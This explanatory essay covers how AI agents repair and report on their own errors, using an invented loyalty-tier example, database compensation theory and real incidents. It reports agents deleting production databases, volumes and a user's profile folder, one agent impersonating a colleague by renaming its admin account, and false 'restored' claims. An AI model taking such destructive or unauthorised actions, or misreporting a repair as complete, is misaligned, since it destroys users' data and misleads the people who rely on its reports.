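# How AI agents should report repairs that may be incomplete

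## What it means to restore a state after an error

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, changes database records and sends messages, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Some of those steps go wrong. An agent may delete the wrong folder, overwrite records nobody asked it to change, or misconfigure a running service. It often tries to repair the damage itself, then tells the user how the repair went. The user, who rarely watched the steps, must decide from that message whether any work remains.

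An agent may report that it "fixed" or "restored" something, but neither word has a settled meaning. *Reflections on Undo*, a paper on undo commands in interactive software, finds no common definition of "undo" because applications interpret it in so many ways. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* surveys theories from database research about how to offset actions that a system cannot reverse, and reports many competing formalisms but no accepted standard theory.

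The *state* of a system is everything it holds at a given moment, including data, settings, permissions and queued work. A *repair* is the set of actions an agent takes to undo the effects of an error, and *restoration* is the intended result. *Residue* is any effect of the error or the repair that remains afterwards.

### The loyalty-tier example

In this invented example, a shop gives each customer a loyalty tier (bronze, silver or gold) that sets their discount. A member of staff asks the shop's agent to correct the tiers of 40 customers. The agent writes an update with too broad a filter, and at 09:40 the update overwrites the tiers of 1,200 customers, including those 40. The agent discovers the mistake within minutes. The shop's database makes a nightly *snapshot*, a stored copy of its state at one moment, and the latest is from 02:00. At 09:52 the agent copies the 1,200 tiers back from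 that snapshot, so each tier now has its 02:00 value.

Between 02:00 and 09:40, however, 37 of these customers had changed tier for legitimate reasons, such as an early order that took them over a spending threshold. The snapshot predates those changes, so the repair has put them back into a tier they had already left, and nothing in the table distinguishes them from the other 1,163.

### Three targets

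A person who hears that the tiers are "restored" could have any of three states in mind. An *earlier state* is the system's state at some chosen moment before the error, usually a moment for which a copy exists. The *pre-error state* is its state immediately before the error. The *error-free present* is the state it would be in now if the error had not happened, including every legitimate change made since.

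Four of the shop's customers show how the targets come apart.

| Customer | At 02:00 | Just before 09:40 | After the repair, 09:52 | At 09:52, had the error not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no change all morning | silver | silver | silver | silver |
| Ben, one of the 37 | silver | gold | silver | gold |
| Carla, one of the 40 | bronze, wrongly | bronze, wrongly | bronze, wrongly | silver |
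| Dev, whose order at 09:45 earns him gold | silver | silver | silver | gold |

The repair reaches the earlier state for all four. It does not reach the pre-error state, because of Ben and the other 36, or the error-free present, because of Ben, Carla and Dev. Carla's tier is wrong in the same way it was before the agent touched it, so the agent has done her no damage. But an agent that had made no error would have finished the job by 09:52, and the 40 corrections are still outstanding. The error-free present also covers things outside the tier table, such as an order at 09:44 on which a customer paid too much because the overwritten tier gave too small a discount.

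Every target also needs a scope that specifies which data to restore. Even when the target is the earlier state, it covers only 1,200 tiers, because restoring the whole shop to its 02:00 state would delete the morning's orders.

The right target depends on the purpose. An accountant who needs the books as they stood at year end wants an earlier state. The shop almost certainly wants the error-free present, because in that state its customers get the discounts they have earned. This is also the hardest target to check. The agent can compare the live table line by line with a copy of the 02:00 state, but somebody has to work out what the error-free present would contain, because no copy of it exists.

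### Compensation

Databases had this problem decades before AI agents did. A database groups operations into *transactions*, each of which must take effect completely or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the database aborts it and uses a log of old values to restore whatever it had changed. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that if another transaction has already read the changed values, the database must abort that one too, then any that read from it, in a chain of "cascading aborts". The standard way to prevent this is to hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it *commits*, and to treat them as permanent from then on.

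Hiding changes causes delays when a transaction lasts a long time, because the transaction holds resources that shorter ones are waiting for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that other work can interleave with. The database guarantees that either every step completes or *compensating transactions* run to amend the partial execution. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel for a trip and then finds no car, it cancels the hotel and the flight.

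A cancellation offsets a booking without erasing it, and Korth and his co-authors made that difference precise. They considered, among other things, transactions that were "committed erroneously", meaning that they broke no database rule but turned out, for outside reasons, to be mistakes. The shop agent's 09:40 update fits this description. Standard recovery cannot undo it, because nothing in the database failed.

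Compensation, as Korth and colleagues describe it, undoes such a transaction according to its meaning. It guarantees a consistent state, which may differ from the one the system would have reached without the mistake. Their example is a customer who returns goods. The original sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the return cancels the order, whether the customer stays on the list, and whether she gets a refund or store credit, none of which can be worked out from a log of old values.

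The same paper gives a formal test for the strictest kind of compensation. Let T be the mistaken transaction, CT its compensating transaction, and dep(T) the set of transactions that read data T had written. Start from a state S. Let X be the history in which T, dep(T) and CT all run, and Y a history in which only dep(T) runs. The compensation is *sound* if

X(S) = Y(S),

that is, if both histories end in the same state. This is the error-free present in symbols. A small calculation shows a case that passes. Suppose a = 10 and b = 5. T adds 2 to a, a dependent transaction adds b to a, and CT subtracts 2. The result is 10 + 2 + 5 − 2 = 15, and without T and CT it would have been 10 + 5 = 15 as well.

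An airline example from the paper fails the test. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and a counter of rejected requests stands at 10. T reserves the last 5 seats. A second customer then asks for 3 seats, and the system rejects the request and raises the counter to 11. When CT cancels T's 5 seats, the number of reserved seats returns to 95, its value before the mistake. Had T never run, the second customer would have got her seats, and the figures would be 98 reserved and 10 rejected. Korth and colleagues regard the actual outcome as unsound but "intuitively acceptable", and for an airline it may be. But anyone who checks the repair by looking at the seat count will find the pre-error value and may conclude that all is well, even though the second customer was refused three seats that are now empty.

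The two cases differ in whether the operations *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the result. Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if every operation of the dependent transactions commutes with every operation of the compensating transaction. Additions and subtractions commute, but a reservation that succeeds only if seats are free does not commute with a cancellation. The shop's repair does not commute with a promotion either. Writing "silver" over a customer's tier and then promoting the customer to gold gives gold, but the reverse order gives silver, which is how Dev lost his promotion.

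The paper also defines weaker standards, under which the compensated history need only preserve some desirable properties of the error-free one, such as an account balance staying above zero. Even these standards require the dependent transactions to meet certain conditions. According to the paper, those conditions are "quite severe" and many transactions in practical systems will not meet them. The theory also excludes "real" actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile, which no later operation can reverse. Full restoration therefore has a rigorous definition, and some repairs provably achieve it, but the proof will not cover most repairs that an AI agent attempts.

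Microsoft's developer guidance, *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, warns that compensation does not necessarily return data to its starting state and that its logic is specific to each application. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs a matching compensation for each completed step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", starting with dependent steps. The order of reversal therefore depends on the log rather than the model's memory of what it did.

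RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if the software finds no compensation for it. RAC describes this as a simplification that may need further work. The assumption is harmless for a tool that only looks things up, but it is false for a tool that sends email. A rollback could then finish without an error even though the message is still in the recipient's inbox. The rollback report would be the same whether there was nothing left to undo or the software didn't know how to undo what was left.

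### Undoing an error while keeping later work

Compensation works forward from the damaged state. Brown and Patterson, in a Berkeley project on system administrators' mistakes, instead returned the system to an earlier state. USENIX's *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, a conference slide that draws on Brown's work, describes three steps. *Rewind* rolls the system back in time, *repair* fixes the error by hand or automatically, and *redo*, which Brown and Patterson elsewhere call *replay*, rolls the system forward again and repeats the user interactions that the rewind removed. A companion slide, USENIX's *Undo for Sysadmin*, gives three uses: reversing a mistyped deletion command, backing out of a software upgrade without losing users' data, and installing a virus filter on a mail server retroactively, so that the replay stops a virus that got through the first time.

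According to the same slide, a stored checkpoint provides only rewind, and the shop's agent stopped at that step. With a log of the morning's orders, it could have returned the tiers to their 02:00 values, run the 40-customer update with the right filter instead of the broad one, and put the orders through the tier rules again. Ben and Dev would then have been gold and Carla silver.

Replay can bring a system closer than any copy can to the state it would be in if the error had never happened. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) showed that replay is practical by building an email store that used it with only a small performance overhead. A single disk could hold days or weeks of the store's log. Outputs that people had already seen were harder to handle. Suppose a user reads a message on Monday, and on Tuesday an operator rewinds the server, adds a filter and replays the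 mail. The filter removes the message. The mailbox is now as it should have been, but it contradicts what the user remembers. The system therefore tracks inconsistencies that are visible from outside and compensates for them. Brown and Patterson's *Rewind, Repair, Replay* acknowledges that the line between recoverable and non-recoverable changes is not easy to draw.

Replay is also limited because a log records only what people did while the error was in force. If a gold customer opened the shop at 09:44, saw a bronze discount and left without buying, there is no order to replay. The error-free present includes what she would have bought, but no log records that.

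*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of target matters when agents modify their own harness, the software around a model that provides its prompts, tools and settings. In each of 300 tasks, a first change altered the harness and a later, legitimate change altered it again. The recovery method then had to undo only the first change. It succeeded only if the effects of the first change were gone, the effects of the later one survived, and everything else was as before.

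| Recovery method | Later change in a different part of the harness | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only the values the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Recovery program written by a language model (EvoUndo) | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full snapshot failed every time because it erased the later change. Sah and colleagues count this as failure "even if it exactly restores the old snapshot". In the same run, a method can therefore score perfectly on restoring the earlier state and zero on producing the present state as it would be without the error. The zero is in a sense built into the design, since every task contained a later change that a full rollback would erase. The middle row, a narrow copy of the affected values, is more informative. It did better than Sah and colleagues' own method,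 which succeeded on no task where the narrow copy failed, but it still failed in nearly half the cases where the later change touched the same part of the harness.

The shop's repair is similar in scope to the narrow copy, since the agent put back only the 1,200 tiers, but the copy it used was nearly eight hours old. If the agent had saved those tiers at 09:39, it could have returned Ben to gold. Sah and colleagues illustrate the underlying point with a setting changed from 30 to 60. The new state contains only the 60, so the 30 is lost unless something recorded it beforehand.

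EvoUndo also shows that whether a state counts as restored depends on which differences one considers. It compares file contents and ignores short-lived details such as timestamps, so the recovered state need not match the original byte for byte. That is sensible for a harness, but not for an auditor who needs to know when a file last changed. Its model of the state also leaves out external services, and the paper says that irreversible effects need compensation instead.

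### Recovery to a safe state

After some errors, no earlier state is worth returning to, or none can be reached. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a definition for these situations in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. In their opening example, an agent installs a routine software update from a compromised server, which adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agent could respond by cutting the network connection and killing the malicious process, by restoring a backup, or by wiping the disk, reinstalling the operating system and changing every password.

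The definition divides all possible states of the computer into harmful and safe ones. Recovery starts from a harmful state s_h and follows a trajectory τ, a sequence of actions and resulting states, to a final state s_T. A reward function R(τ) scores how well the trajectory matches what people value in a recovery. The best policy π* is then

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe,

where the expectation is over the trajectories a policy produces and S_safe is the set of states in which the agent has mitigated or remedied the original harm as far as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to the state before the error. A wiped and reinstalled computer can satisfy it while matching none of the three targets. So could the shop, if the agent suspended all tier discounts until a person had sorted out the table.

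This is a reasonable goal for an agent in an emergency but a poor definition of "restored", because it depends on two judgements that the state of the system does not settle. The first is what counts as safe, which Li and colleagues leave to an assumed harm classifier so that they can study recovery separately from detection. The second is how good a recovery is, for which they collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recovery involves trade-offs with no single correct answer.

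Overall, the raters preferred fast, tightly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough. If users want the same from agents, agents will often, and rightly, stop before everything is restored, and users will depend on the report to learn what the agent left undone.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop's agent had also emailed the 1,200 customers at 09:41 to announce their new tiers. It can delete the messages from the shop's "sent" folder, which makes the shop's own records match the pre-error state, but the customers have still read them. Whether the state is restored depends on whether it includes the customers' inboxes, and for any purpose the shop cares about, it does. The agent can then only offer *compensation* in the broad sense, an action that offsets an effect it cannot erase. Here that means emailing a correction, which leaves customers with two messages they would not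 have received without the error.

An agent publishes a file containing a database password, notices after two minutes, and deletes the file. Every file is now as it was before, but anyone who saw the password may still have it. The right repair is to replace the password, which deliberately moves the system away from its pre-error state. It also moves the system away from the error-free present, in which the old password would still be in use. An agent that aimed at any of the three targets would leave the old password valid. The definition by Li and colleagues handles this case better because it counts a state as safe if the leaked password opens nothing, whether or not that state matches an earlier one.

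An agent might add a faulty function to a shared program, and two colleagues might then write code that calls it. If the agent reverts its change, their code stops running. In Korth et al.'s terms, the colleagues' changes are dependent transactions, and reverting them too would be a cascading abort. Leaving them broken violates a rule the paper suggests for compensation, that undoing a transaction should preserve whatever its dependents had properly established. A better repair would replace the faulty function with a correct one under the same name.

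The code case also shows that the error-free present can be an ambiguous target. If the function had never existed, the two colleagues might have written their own or done something quite different. The formal definition allows for this, since it accepts *any* history of the dependent transactions as the comparison, and different histories can end in different states. For loyalty tiers, the error-free present is close to a single answer because fixed rules turn orders into tiers. Where people have made choices in response to the error, there may be many possible answers, so a claim to have reached "the" state without the error means less.

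### Claim and fact

Once the target and scope are fixed, a repair has either reached the target or missed it. An agent can wrongly report success when the repair missed the target, or failure when the repair reached it.

| | The repair reached the target | The repair missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims "restored" | accurate claim of success | false success |
| The agent claims "not restored" | false pessimism | accurate admission of failure |

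The choice of target can change which cell a report belongs in. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "All 1,200 tiers restored." If the reader takes this to mean the 02:00 values, the claim is accurate. If the reader takes it to mean the tiers customers held before the mistake, it is a false success, because 37 customers' tiers differ from those. This can happen without the agent lying or miscounting, because the sentence doesn't state the target and the reader has to assume one.

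*False success*, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts, is the more obvious danger, because people stop looking for remaining damage. *False pessimism*, a report of failure after a repair that worked, also does harm. Suppose the agent had repaired all 1,200 tiers correctly by 09:52, with Ben and Dev at gold and Carla at silver, and had then reported that the restoration had failed. A staff member who believes the report may reload the 02:00 snapshot that afternoon and lose a day of legitimate changes to repair damage that no longer exists. An agent that reported "not restored" after every repair would never falsely claim success, but its users would soon have no reason to read its reports.

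## Where damage remains after a repair

By 09:52, when the shop agent finished copying 1,200 tiers back from the snapshot, its mistake had spread wrong values from the tier table to three other places, and the repair itself had caused a side effect.

- The shop's website keeps a temporary copy of each customer's tier, a *cache*, for one hour, so that it need not query the database for every page. Some of those copies hold wrong tiers.
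- A mailing program that announces tier changes has emailed 212 customers.
- A report that the shop produces for its marketing team at 09:45 has copied the wrong values into a file.
- All 1,200 rows now have a modification time of 09:52, because the database notes when a row last changed and the repair was a change.

If the agent compares the 1,200 tiers with the snapshot, all of them will match. That comparison covers none of the four items above, and it cannot reveal Ben's lost promotion either.

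### Writes that no copy holds

The 02:00 snapshot lacked the later promotions of Ben and 36 other customers. Agents easily miss this kind of loss because a row with "silver" instead of "gold" looks normal, whereas a missing row might show up in a count. Evidence of the loss has to come from a separate record of the changes, such as the shop's order log.

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost about six hours of database writes in January 2017. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer was trying to repair replication, the process that keeps a second database server in step with the first. The engineer meant to empty the data directory on the second server but emptied the one on the first, deleting about 300 GB within a second or two. The daily backups turned out not to exist because the backup program was the wrong version for the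 database and failed each time. The receiving mail server had rejected the failure notices. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had happened to make at 17:20 for a test.

GitLab restored that copy and estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The exact period of the loss is uncertain because the postmortem gives its end as 00:00 in one passage and 23:30 in another. The code was on separate storage, so GitLab recreated some of the lost projects from their code repositories, but without the issues and merge requests (proposed code changes) that had existed only in the database. A user who had started a project that evening would have seen it reappear, apparently restored, but with its issues missing.

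GitHub, which offers a similar service, could count some of the writes missing from its main databases after a failure because the logs survived. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how maintenance work cut a network link for 43 seconds. In that time, software moved the main databases from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. The East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast servers then took in nearly 40 minutes of new ones, so neither had a complete set. GitHub kept the West Coast data and saved the East Coast logs. In one busy group of databases, 954 writes had not reached the West Coast.

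GitHub set its public status to green at 23:03 UTC on 22 October, after confirming "the integrity and proper operation of all systems". When it published the analysis on 30 October, its staff were still working out which stranded writes they could merge automatically and which would require contacting users. Users had already repeated some of the writes, so replaying the whole log could have created duplicates.

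### Caches, replicas and search indexes

The shop's cache keeps a customer's discount level for an hour, so the website can give a false picture of whether a repair worked. Suppose Ana opened the website at 09:45 and saw a bronze discount. She will keep seeing bronze until 10:45, although her database row has correctly read "silver" since 09:52. Suppose Ben, already promoted to gold, opened the website at 09:20. He will keep seeing gold until 10:20, although his row has wrongly read "silver" since 09:52. Someone who checks both customers on the website at 10:00 will see the wrong level for Ana and the right one for Ben, even though Ana's row is correct and Ben's is wrong.

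An agent usually queries the database directly, but customers see what the cache serves. To find stale entries, the agent has to look up the value the way a customer would and check how old the answer is.

*Replicas*, copies of a database that share the work of answering queries, cause a similar problem. By 11:12 UTC on 22 October, GitHub had all its main databases running on the East Coast again, but dozens of replicas were still several hours behind. The system spread queries across all the replicas, so a user could see current data on one page and data from the early morning on the next. A single test query might have reached an up-to-date replica and passed.

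Replicas left to catch up on their own can take longer than expected. On its status page, GitHub (2018) forecast at 07:35 that data would be consistent within an hour and a half. It gave new forecasts of within an hour at 08:19, an hour and a half at 09:47, and an hour at 11:56, but the replicas did not catch up until 16:24. GitHub later attributed the early estimate to a straight-line extrapolation. The replicas caught up more slowly as time went on, and at one point the delays grew, because users in Europe and the United States had started their working day and were adding new writes.

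A *search index* is another copy of the data, arranged for fast lookup. In many systems, the application updates the index whenever it saves a record. An agent that repairs records with a direct database command bypasses the application, so the index keeps its old contents. Staff who then search for gold customers get an outdated list, even though each record they open from it shows the right tier. Searching for a few of the repaired records would reveal the problem, and rebuilding the index would fix it.

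### Metadata, identifiers and settings

All 1,200 customer rows now have a modification time of 09:52, so any program that processes "rows changed since the last run" will pick them all up. Before the error, the rows of Ben and the other 36 had modification times later than 02:00, so anyone looking for changes missing from the snapshot could have started with them. The 09:40 update overwrote those times, and the repair overwrote them again.

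It is unclear whether the agent should set the times back. The rows did change at 09:52, and an auditor would want to know that, but those times are unhelpful to a program that sends out changed records. The agent will probably overlook the question if it compares only the values it meant to repair.

A restored file can also have the wrong owner and permissions. On many systems, a file that an agent copies back from a backup belongs to the account that did the copying and gets that account's default permissions. A payroll file could therefore have all the correct figures but be open to many employees who shouldn't see it. An agent can detect this by comparing each file's owner and permissions with those in the backup, but not by comparing contents alone.

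After a rollback, a database can give new records the same identifiers as lost ones. Databases typically number records in sequence, so restoring one to its state at 17:20 also resets the next free number to what it was then. An old link to a lost comment could then lead to a different person's comment. GitLab prevented this by raising every counter by 100,000 before it reopened the site. The repair left a gap in the numbering, which the engineers accepted as less harmful than reused identifiers.

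The copy that GitLab restored also had no *webhooks*, settings that make one system notify another when something happens. GitLab's routine for making test copies removes webhooks so that a test system does not send real notifications. The engineers knew this and built a second database from the original snapshot to recover the webhooks. An agent that did not know how GitLab had made the copy would have had no reason to check for missing webhooks.

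### Queued and half-finished work

Systems often put tasks in a queue to run later, and a queued task may carry its own copy of the data. If messages had still been waiting in the shop's mailing program at 09:52, they would have contained the wrong tiers, and the program would have sent them after the repair. An agent can't find such messages by inspecting the tier table. It has to list the queued tasks and check when the system created each one.

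Pausing a queue protects it from bad data but leaves a backlog to process later. During its incident, GitHub stopped delivering webhooks and building Pages, the websites it generates from users' files. By the time the databases were in sync, more than five million webhook events and 80,000 builds were waiting. When GitHub restarted the queue, the system dropped about 200,000 of the events because they had passed an internal age limit. The engineers noticed, stopped the queue again and raised the limit. The databases were back in their original arrangement by then, and the events were lost because of how long the repair took rather than because of the original fault.

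An agent can also forget to lift the pause. Suppose the shop's agent switched off the mailing program before restoring the tiers, to avoid a second wave of announcements. The shop would then send no tier emails until somebody switched the program back on.

Work under way when an error occurs can end up finished in one store and unfinished in another. GitLab's outage set its database back to 17:20 but did not affect its code repositories. As a result, some merge requests appeared as open although their code was already in the main version, and the database had no record of automated test runs that had happened. Neither store was corrupt, so the mismatch was visible only when someone compared the two.

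### Copies in other systems

The 09:45 report is a separate copy of the data, so even if the agent corrects every row in the database, the old values will remain in the file on the marketing team's drive and on any laptop that has downloaded it. Reading a table doesn't change it, so an agent that looks only at the table cannot tell who has read it. If the shop keeps access logs and a list of scheduled exports, the agent can use them to find where copies went in those twelve minutes.

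Agents hold copies too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep memories and other records between sessions in *Always-On Agents*. They point out that nothing in such an agent stops a deleted record from surviving in a summary or another derived copy, and they conclude that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on recovering it. If a customer-service agent noted "Ana is bronze" at 09:45, it might still quote that to her weeks later.

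In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes what happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, his small company, whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. This erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. PocketOS restored another backup, which was three months old. Customers who had signed up since then had no account in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe still had them on record and was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

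The press accounts disagree about whether PocketOS permanently lost data. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the data from the months after the old backup as permanently lost. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), written for Railway, states that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports both that clean-up was expected to take weeks and that the data was recovered.

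Most of the disagreement comes from timing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane published his account a little over 30 hours later, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible, and Jacobs's article relies on that account. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Live Science also quotes an email in which Railway confirms that it restored the data, so the three months of records were not lost for good. The claim that *everything* came back rests on Railway, which had a reputation to protect. Crane's message does not say that the recovery was complete, and Tom's Hardware writes "apparently in full".

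Crane had also been wrong about the backups, though understandably. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer has set up backups. The damage looked worse than it was, so PocketOS manually rebuilt bookings that still existed elsewhere.

Recovering the database would still have left work to do. The recovered data presumably ended at the moment of deletion, and the rental firms had since been working from the three-month-old copy, with bookings reconstructed from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Somebody had to merge the two versions, and neither Crane nor Railway has described how that went.

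### Messages, payments and actions an agent repeats

The agent cannot unsend the 212 emails. It may also overlook them, because the mailing program sent them in response to the tier changes and the agent's own steps include no email command. The mail server's delivery log would list them.

A restore can also cause an agent to send or pay for something twice. Many agent frameworks save *checkpoints* of the agent's conversation and working state so that it can resume from an earlier step after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets that state but doesn't undo what the agent has done in the world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent asked to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer and then contacts a receipt service, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. With no record of having paid,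 the agent pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Banks usually guard against repeated requests by requiring a unique reference on each one and ignoring any request that reuses a reference. This works for conventional software, which sends an identical request when it retries. But a language model rewrites the request and may generate a new reference, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues note that setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness, does not solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

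One test used the coding tool Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. A second test involved a single-use approval. A manager approves one deletion, the agent uses the approval, and an employee then rewinds the agent to a point when it still held the approval. Both attempts to reuse the approval on a different customer's data succeeded when the server checked only its signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

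These small numbers come from one model in a simulated setting, where the checkpoint came just before the irreversible step. The 10 out of 10 result therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it occurs in practice. Zheng and colleagues collected problem reports from 12 agent frameworks and found related complaints in all of them, such as CrewAI sending emails twice. Most are users' reports, and they vary in kind. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding cannot undo effects outside the framework.

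The restored agent's report will be wrong even if the agent is honest. It remembers one transfer of $500 and will report one, but the account was debited twice. The duplicate isn't obvious from the bank's records, because each payment has its own reference and looks legitimate. To find it, someone has to compare the bank statement with the original request, which called for only one transfer.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. It would return the recorded answer if the call meant the same thing as before, and block the call if the meaning had changed. They have not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five frameworks behave when they resume, describes a related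 system called Crab. Crab gives a restored agent stored responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

A change an agent makes outside its own state can also remain after a run in which nothing crashes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. The account kept its new name, and restoring the agent's own state would not have changed it back.

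Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but the response did not remove the faulty state in any run. A language model annotated the runs, and most were question-answering tasks with few outside effects, so the result is better evidence of how poorly agents respond to warnings than of how often outside damage persists.

### Decisions people made on wrong data

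Suppose a marketing manager opens the 09:45 report at 10:15 and uses it to decide who gets printed invitations to a sale for gold customers. The tier table was repaired at 09:52, but the invitations will still go to the wrong people, and correcting the report afterwards won't change the order at the printer.

In Korth and colleagues' database terms, the manager's choice is a dependent transaction, but no log connects it to the data the manager relied on, so the agent can't find it with a query. Somebody has to work out who saw the wrong values and ask each person what they did with them.

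People also make decisions because data is missing. Crane recounts that on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Staff had to improvise, and whatever they agreed with those customers still stood after the database was restored, although the restored data could not have included those agreements.

### New damage done by the repair

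Dev lost his promotion because of the repair, not the original mistake. An agent tends to miss this kind of damage because it treats the repair as reversing a list of effects and checks the items on that list, and Dev's promotion was not on it. A copy of the table made at 09:51, just before the repair, would have shown the change.

An agent that cleans up after itself also needs to distinguish what it created from what was already there. In August 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that he had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up his system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, which relies solely on that post, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete it. It misread a Unix-style path on the Windows computer, mistook the user's profile folder for the backup, and deleted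 the folder.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports a larger accident during a cleanup. Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys servers according to a written description. The file describing his existing systems was missing, so the agent created duplicates. Grigorev asked it to remove them and then supplied the file. The agent followed the file, which also described a second, live website, and destroyed both sites, a database holding two and a half years of records, and the database's snapshots. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

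In late July 2026, an agent wiped a live database while trying to repair its structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) draws on a Reddit post by the developer, who had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and let it fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, which changes a database's structure by running a series of stored files called *migrations*. To plan a change, Prisma replays the migrations in a scratch database called the shadow database. The incident entry and a Russian news report, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, agree that the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's.

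The AI Incident Database records that Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Madden is promoting a new version without a shadow database, but this description of the old version matches a warning in its documentation. After dropping the tables, Prisma began rebuilding them from the project's outdated migration files. According to Antipov, the files contained no definitions for two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, so those two disappeared entirely. The other tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools and all user accounts and reviews. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the material from backups and other sources.

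The agent told the developer at once that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. A more optimistic agent could have refilled the tables it found and assumed the repair was complete. The migration files are the obvious place to check what the structure should be, but they lack the BlogPost and ApiKey tables, so a database rebuilt from them would match them and still be missing both. To notice the gap, the agent would have had to check another source, such as the application code that reads those tables.

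### Residue that disappears, stays or grows

Damage that remains after a repair may need no action or may get worse every hour. We can sort the shop's remaining damage by what happens if nobody does anything after 09:52.

| Residue in the shop | Course over time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tiers in the cache | disappears by 10:52 | each cached copy expires after one hour |
| Emails to 212 customers | stays constant | no further emails go out, and nobody can recall the ones sent |
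| Modification time of 09:52 on 1,200 rows | stays roughly constant | a row gets a new time only when someone next changes it |
| The 09:45 report | grows | people forward the file and act on it |
| Lost promotions of Ben and 36 others | grows | each new order gets too small a discount |

The last row depends on how the shop promotes customers. Suppose it promotes them when an order takes them over the spending threshold. Ben has already crossed the threshold, so no later order will trigger his promotion again. The number of wrong tiers stays at 37, but if each of these customers orders once a week, the shop overcharges on 37 more orders every week. Similarly, for the PocketOS customers whom Stripe billed without an account, each billing date would have added another charge to sort out.

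Temporary residue can cause permanent damage. A customer who orders at 10:30, while the cache holds the wrong tier, pays the wrong price, and that order remains after the cached copy expires. When the cache clears at 10:52, the shop also loses its most direct record of which customers were seeing wrong tiers. An agent that waits until then to check the website will find correct tiers for Ana and most of the others, but no sign of the orders that went through at the wrong price.

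## What evidence can show that a repair is complete

An agent that reports "fixed" without qualification is making a *completeness claim*, a statement that nothing remains to repair. The claim covers the tier table, the cache, the queue, the customers' inboxes and any place nobody has thought of, but a check examines only one place at one moment. Although one wrong tier is enough to refute the claim, finding 1,200 correct tiers does not prove it, because damage may remain elsewhere, such as in a file on the marketing team's drive.

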